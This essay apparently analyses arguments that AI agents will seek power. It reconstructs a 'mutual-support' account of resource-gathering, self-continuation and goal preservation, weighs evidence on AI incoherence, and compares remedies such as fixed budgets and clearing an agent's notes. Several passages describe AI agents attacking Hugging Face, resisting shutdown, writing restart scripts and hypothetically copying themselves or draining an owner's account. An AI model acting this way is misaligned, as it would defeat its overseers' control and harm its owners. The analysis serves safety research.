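In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to confuse. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that these agents will pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. In defining the instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom states Goal Realization and infers Goal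 Pursuit from it, but neither claim implies Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he hopes his employer will keep paying him. But he wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people who want money also want to rule the world, and most people would find ruling it unappealing even if they thought they could do it.

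Defenders of the argument often try to fill the gap by pointing out that training can give an AI the wrong goals. Thorstad replies that slightly wrong goals aren't enough. An AI that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to care far too little about disempowering people, or care about something else so much that nothing could outweigh it. He doesn't think the familiar examples of training gone wrong show goals nearly this extreme. One agent trained to open chests with keys started collecting keys and ignoring the chests, but it was a very simple system. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up cancer research, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

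A good answer in a chat is weak evidence of how an agent will act when it has tools and a task to finish. The models that attacked Hugging Face could presumably have explained why people shouldn't break into a company's servers. But they were trying to pass a test, and they didn't come close to disempowering anyone. The attack therefore supports Goal Pursuit but doesn't make the catastrophic claim more or less likely.

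Counting goals, as Turner and colleagues do, doesn't fill the gap either. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states that an agent can never leave once it enters. In the small tree with the final states Off, A, B and C, we could replace Off with four ways of counting sheep. There would then be seven final states, and for 4/7 of all goals the best one would be a sheep state. If such counts predict behaviour, developers can deal with shutdown resistance by telling agents about Dreamland. If a clever agent would regard all sheep-counting as much the same, we can't infer much about its choice from the number of states, and the original count is also weak evidence that it would resist shutdown.

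### The argument without a unified goal

Thorstad does not dispute the first step, though he notes that it may not be obvious that artificial agents have goals and optimise for them. The mutual-support account does not assume a unified goal, so it needs other premises instead. Nobody seems to have published this version of the argument, so the right-hand column is a reconstruction.

| Standard argument | Mutual-support version |
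| --- | --- |
| The system has a final goal. | The system tends to gather resources, stay in operation and keep its aims. No single goal has to recommend all three. |
| The three subgoals would help with almost any final goal. | In this system's surroundings, having some of these things helps it to get or keep the others. |
| The system recognises this and can plan accordingly. | What the system has affects what it later tries to get, through its notes, retraining or selection among copies. |
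| (no counterpart) | The coupling is strong enough to restore the tendencies as fast as they fade. |
| (no counterpart) | Something once pushed the tendencies past their tipping point. |
| It therefore seeks all three. | It therefore goes on seeking all three after whatever started them has gone. |
| It seeks enough to disempower people. | It seeks enough to disempower people. |

In the standard argument, usefulness is a relation between a subgoal and a goal, and one can assess it by reasoning alone. In the mutual-support version, it is a relation between things the system has, so assessing it requires facts about the system's situation, such as the terms of its hosting contract. Foresight also matters less. The standard agent rents a server because it expects the server to help, while an agent in a loop of mutual support may rent one because its notes record that this went well last time.

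The premise about history implies that two copies of the shop's agent could have the same weights, job and permissions, yet only one might be stuck in a loop, because it had a profitable March and filled its notes with advice about money. An inspector couldn't tell the copies apart by examining the model before release, and would have to read their records.

Dropping the assumption of a unified goal is less of an improvement over the most careful versions of the standard argument. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, doesn't assume that an AI's objectives are simple, long-term or the same in all circumstances, and he allows that a planning agent might consist of many parts that don't plan. His argument does require the system to plan and to have some understanding of what power would get it. If the objectives are faulty and the system misbehaves in pursuit of them,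 he expects it to seek power by default. He mentions in a footnote that one might make a similar case with less talk of agency, by asking how behaviour learned in training will generalise, but he thinks the argument is strongest when it relies on planning. The mutual-support version gives up that strength to cover systems whose planning is patchy or whose plans are unrelated.

### Are AI systems too incoherent to seek power?

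Some researchers doubt that advanced AI will have anything like a stable goal. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that the usual fears assume "supercoherence", meaning that a superintelligent machine would pursue a well-defined goal far more consistently than any person or institution does. People are the most intelligent animals, yet they often change their minds and undermine their own plans. He suggested that greater intelligence tends to make an agent *less* coherent, and called this the hot mess theory.

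To test it, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists he knew. Some of them drew up a list of 60 organisms, people, institutions and machine-learning models. Five people ranked the list by intelligence, and six others by coherence. Among living creatures, institutions and AI models, the more intelligent entries were judged less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot experiment, and the raters disagreed a good deal about coherence. He also points out that a crow might seem less coherent than a sea anemone only because we understand less of its behavior.

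Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, went on to measure inconsistency in AI models directly. (Sohl-Dickstein is one of the colleagues.) They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues define error incoherence as variance divided by total error. Suppose the shop's agent should order 100 leaflets. If it orders 130 every time, its average squared error is 900, all from bias, so its incoherence is 0. If it orders 70 half the time and 130 the other half, its average squared error is still 900, but all from variance, so its incoherence is 1.

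They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. Hard questions take longer, which could account for some of this. But even on a single question, a model's longer attempts were less consistent than its shorter ones, although about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but no more consistent on the hardest ones, and perhaps less.

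Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail at complicated tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. In their summary, they imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry, and lets the plant melt down.

The paper drew criticism at once. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the share of a model's errors due to variance does not indicate how dangerous the model is. By that measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost entirely incoherent, however powerful it was, and a rock would count as perfectly coherent. One of the researchers agreed in a reply that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and said they had measured the consistency of errors across samples.

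The incoherence measure shows whether a second run would go wrong in the same way as the first, not whether the model pursues anything steadily within a run. An agent asked to write the same advert in two runs could score as highly incoherent if it hid a copy of itself in the first and emptied its owner's bank account in the second.

If the objection is right and AI systems have no stable goals, the standard argument loses its first step, or at least needs Carlsmith's weaker one. The mutual-support version does not use that step. An agent might rent servers out of habit, restart because of a script, and keep its old instructions because it checks them against a backup, and these behaviors could still sustain one another. Showing that a system has no consistent goal would therefore no longer be enough to show that it won't persistently seek power.

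Sohl-Dickstein is also somewhat reassured that incoherent systems won't take us by surprise, because their incoherence will be obvious at every stage of development. A loop of mutually supporting subgoals could make this less reassuring, because strong coupling between them isn't visible until something triggers it.

### Can an incoherent agent complete the loop?

The best reply is that a loop of mutually supporting subgoals takes sustained work to maintain, and incoherent agents are bad at long tasks. To pay next month's server bill, the shop's agent has to find a client, do the job, send an invoice and pay the host. If this takes 40 steps and each succeeds 98% of the time, the agent completes them all only about 45% of the time. Hägele and colleagues argue more generally that variance tends to build up over a sequence of actions unless something corrects it. When they averaged a model's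 answers to a question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but an agent can't average over actions like sending an invoice.

But the agent can often try again. With three attempts a month, its chance of paying the bill rises from 45% to 83%, provided that a failed attempt does little harm. Mistakes it can't undo are more serious. If there is a 10% chance each month that it deletes its notes or sends its savings to the wrong address, its chance of lasting a year is about 28%. A population of agents could survive that rate of accidents, because the careful or lucky ones would replace those that failed.

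More capable agents may also manage the work while remaining incoherent. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. On an arbitrary scale, an agent with capability 10 that applies 80% of it coherently has an effective capability of 8, while one with capability 100 that applies only 30% coherently has 30.

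The evidence for this reply is mixed. The OpenLife agents never came close to paying for themselves, even though the researchers had designed them around their own persistence. The Hugging Face attackers, by contrast, sustained a complicated project by handing notes to one another, though they had a shared goal to organise them. Hägele and colleagues also used models available in the summer of 2025, and commenters on the critical post pointed out that AI companies are working hard to make models stay on track for longer. The reply convincingly explains why no agent yet earns its own living, but it is risky to rely on for the next few years.

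The reply is also weaker against the other half of the loop, in which success changes what the agent tries to do. Suppose each session nudges the agent's notes slightly towards or away from seeking money, with an average nudge of 0.01 towards it and a standard deviation of 0.1. For a single session, bias² is 0.0001 and variance is 0.01, so variance makes up 99% of their sum and the agent looks like a hot mess. After 1,000 independent nudges, the average total is 10 and its standard deviation is about 3.2. Bias² is then 100 and variance is 10, so variance makes up only 9% of their sum. The agent can therefore drift steadily towards seeking money even if its individual sessions look erratic.

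Those numbers are made up, and the result depends on the notes keeping every nudge and on one session's mistakes not spreading to the next. When mistakes spread, as they can within one long task, inconsistency may grow instead. Retraining is more likely to produce a steady push. Hägele and colleagues warn that if a training objective differs from what the developers intended, that difference could come to cause most of the errors that very capable models make. A developer who retrains an agent on its own successful sessions, without noticing that these tend to be the ones with extra servers, is using such an objective.

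### A narrower argument

The standard argument is meant to apply to a system that plays chess as much as to one that books flights. The mutual-support version applies only to systems that can keep what they gain and change their behaviour as a result. If developers freeze an agent's weights, wipe its memory after each session and pay for its servers themselves, this version gives no reason to expect the agent to seek power, whatever its goal. It therefore could not have supported general predictions about AI like those Omohundro made in 2008.

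Thorstad would probably count this as progress. He thinks arguments about power-seeking have tried to conclude too much from too few assumptions, and he suggests that they may need more detail about a system's architecture, how it learns and the environment that trains it. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he also asks whether a threat is "durable", meaning that no simple technical change would remove it. The mutual-support version has some difficulty meeting this test, because its conditions are design choices that a developer could quickly reverse. The threat can be durable only if people have reasons to leave those conditions in place. They have some reasons, because memory makes an agent more useful and an agent with its own budget needs less supervision.

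The new premises also make the conclusion less likely for any given system. If each of the three (feedback, strong coupling and a suitable history) held in half of all systems, independently of the others, only one system in eight would have a self-sustaining loop. But they are unlikely to be independent, since an agent with a wallet, a long memory and months of unsupervised work could meet all three. The risk would therefore be concentrated in a few kinds of product.

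None of this answers Thorstad's question about how much power an agent would seek. In the three-tendency model, a strongly coupled cluster settles at a strength of 1, but the equations don't specify whether 1 stands for a spare server or a whole data centre. The amount of power depends on where the support levels off. A loop based on paying server bills might stop growing at quite a modest size, once the agent can pay to run all day. A loop based on copying could grow for much longer, because each new copy can earn the money for another.

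Another reason the step to catastrophe is harder without a unified goal is that disempowering humanity against determined resistance would seem to require an agent with a plan. Carlsmith compares a power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. He expects AI to be more dangerous because it would work out how to defeat the people opposing it. A set of habits that happen to support one another might be closer to the contamination, or to a computer virus, which he mentions as an intermediate case. Such habits could still be expensive and tiresome to remove.

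On the other hand, habits can operate without any weighing of downsides. Thorstad stays out of the bank because he compares the money with other things he cares about, but a restart script runs without any such comparison. In his 2024 paper, he criticizes writers for imagining a "wise fool", an AI clever enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to see or care why it shouldn't. The mutual-support version can easily explain the foolishness, since the system as a whole may never consider the question, but it must still explain the cleverness. Perhaps the most likely dangerous case is a mixed one, in which the parts are very good at narrow jobs such as finding money or getting around a block, and no part is responsible for the overall result.

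### Three kinds of remedy

If the accounts give different causes for the cluster, they should also imply different remedies. No study appears to have compared these remedies, so the table lists only the results expected under each account.

| Remedy | Single-goal account | Mutual-support account | Separate-behaviours account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change the goal | Removes the cluster, if the new goal gives no reason for it | Prevents a loop from starting, but may come too late to stop one | Does little |
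| Weaken the links | Limits what the system can do, but it still wants the same things | Makes the whole cluster fade once nothing else drives it | Does little, except for the ban on training on its own records |
| Correct behaviours one at a time | The system looks for other means to the same end | Works while the correction lasts, and may bring down the rest | Works, one behaviour at a time |

On the single-goal account, the obvious remedy is to change the goal, but not every change would help. If the owner moves the agent from adverts to bookkeeping, it will still have most of its old reasons for wanting servers. A better goal would give the agent no reason to outlast its task, or would give great weight to stopping when told. The case for this remedy would be strongest if the cluster of subgoals faded soon after such a change, even though the agent kept its wallet and notes throughout.

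Weakening the links means changing the agent's circumstances. The owner could pay the host directly and give the agent a fixed monthly budget, with anything left over going back to the shop, so a good month would not give the agent more to spend. The owner could also delete old notes, and the developer could refuse to train new versions on the agent's own records. The budget reduces what the agent's tendencies can achieve, and the other two measures reduce how much those achievements can affect the tendencies.

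Because the coupling strength is the product of these two effects, small reductions in both can be enough to stop the loop. In the worked example, the coupling strength was 1.25, and the loop needed at least 1 to persist. Cutting only one effect by 15% leaves 1.06, so the loop can still persist, but cutting both by 15% brings the strength below the threshold, to 0.90. In practice nobody knows the starting figure, so a cautious developer would cut much further.

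Fixing an agent's budget or clearing its notes has drawbacks. An agent with a fixed budget can't buy more adverts in December when they would pay for themselves, and one without its notes will repeat old mistakes. On the single-goal account, the remedy also doesn't solve the main problem, because a capable planner with a fixed budget has a reason to look for money elsewhere. Evidence for the remedy would be a cluster of subgoals that persisted after the agent's goal changed, then faded when somebody fixed the budget or cleared the notes.

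Correcting behaviours one at a time is closest to what developers already do, and it is the right approach if the behaviours are separate. Clear instructions stopped Gemini from resisting shutdown without anyone first having to find a hidden drive. If each correction lasts and leaves the other behaviours unchanged, that is a sign that this approach suits the system. If the agent stops writing restart scripts but starts asking colleagues to restart it, it is probably pursuing a goal. If the scripts return a month after the correction ends, and nobody has retrained the agent or changed its task, the other tendencies may have brought them back.

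Training an agent on its own records could close a loop of mutually supporting subgoals, or it could strengthen three unrelated habits that each happened to help with the job. A developer who avoids such training, or who first removes the sessions in which the agent took more than it needed, doesn't have to know which account is true. Nor does the developer need to know this to decide what to change first. If the developer changes the goal and waits before changing the budget or the notes, the cluster's response will help show which account is right. Changing everything at once might fix the agent without showing what had been wrong with it, though that would be reasonable if the agent were already causing harm.
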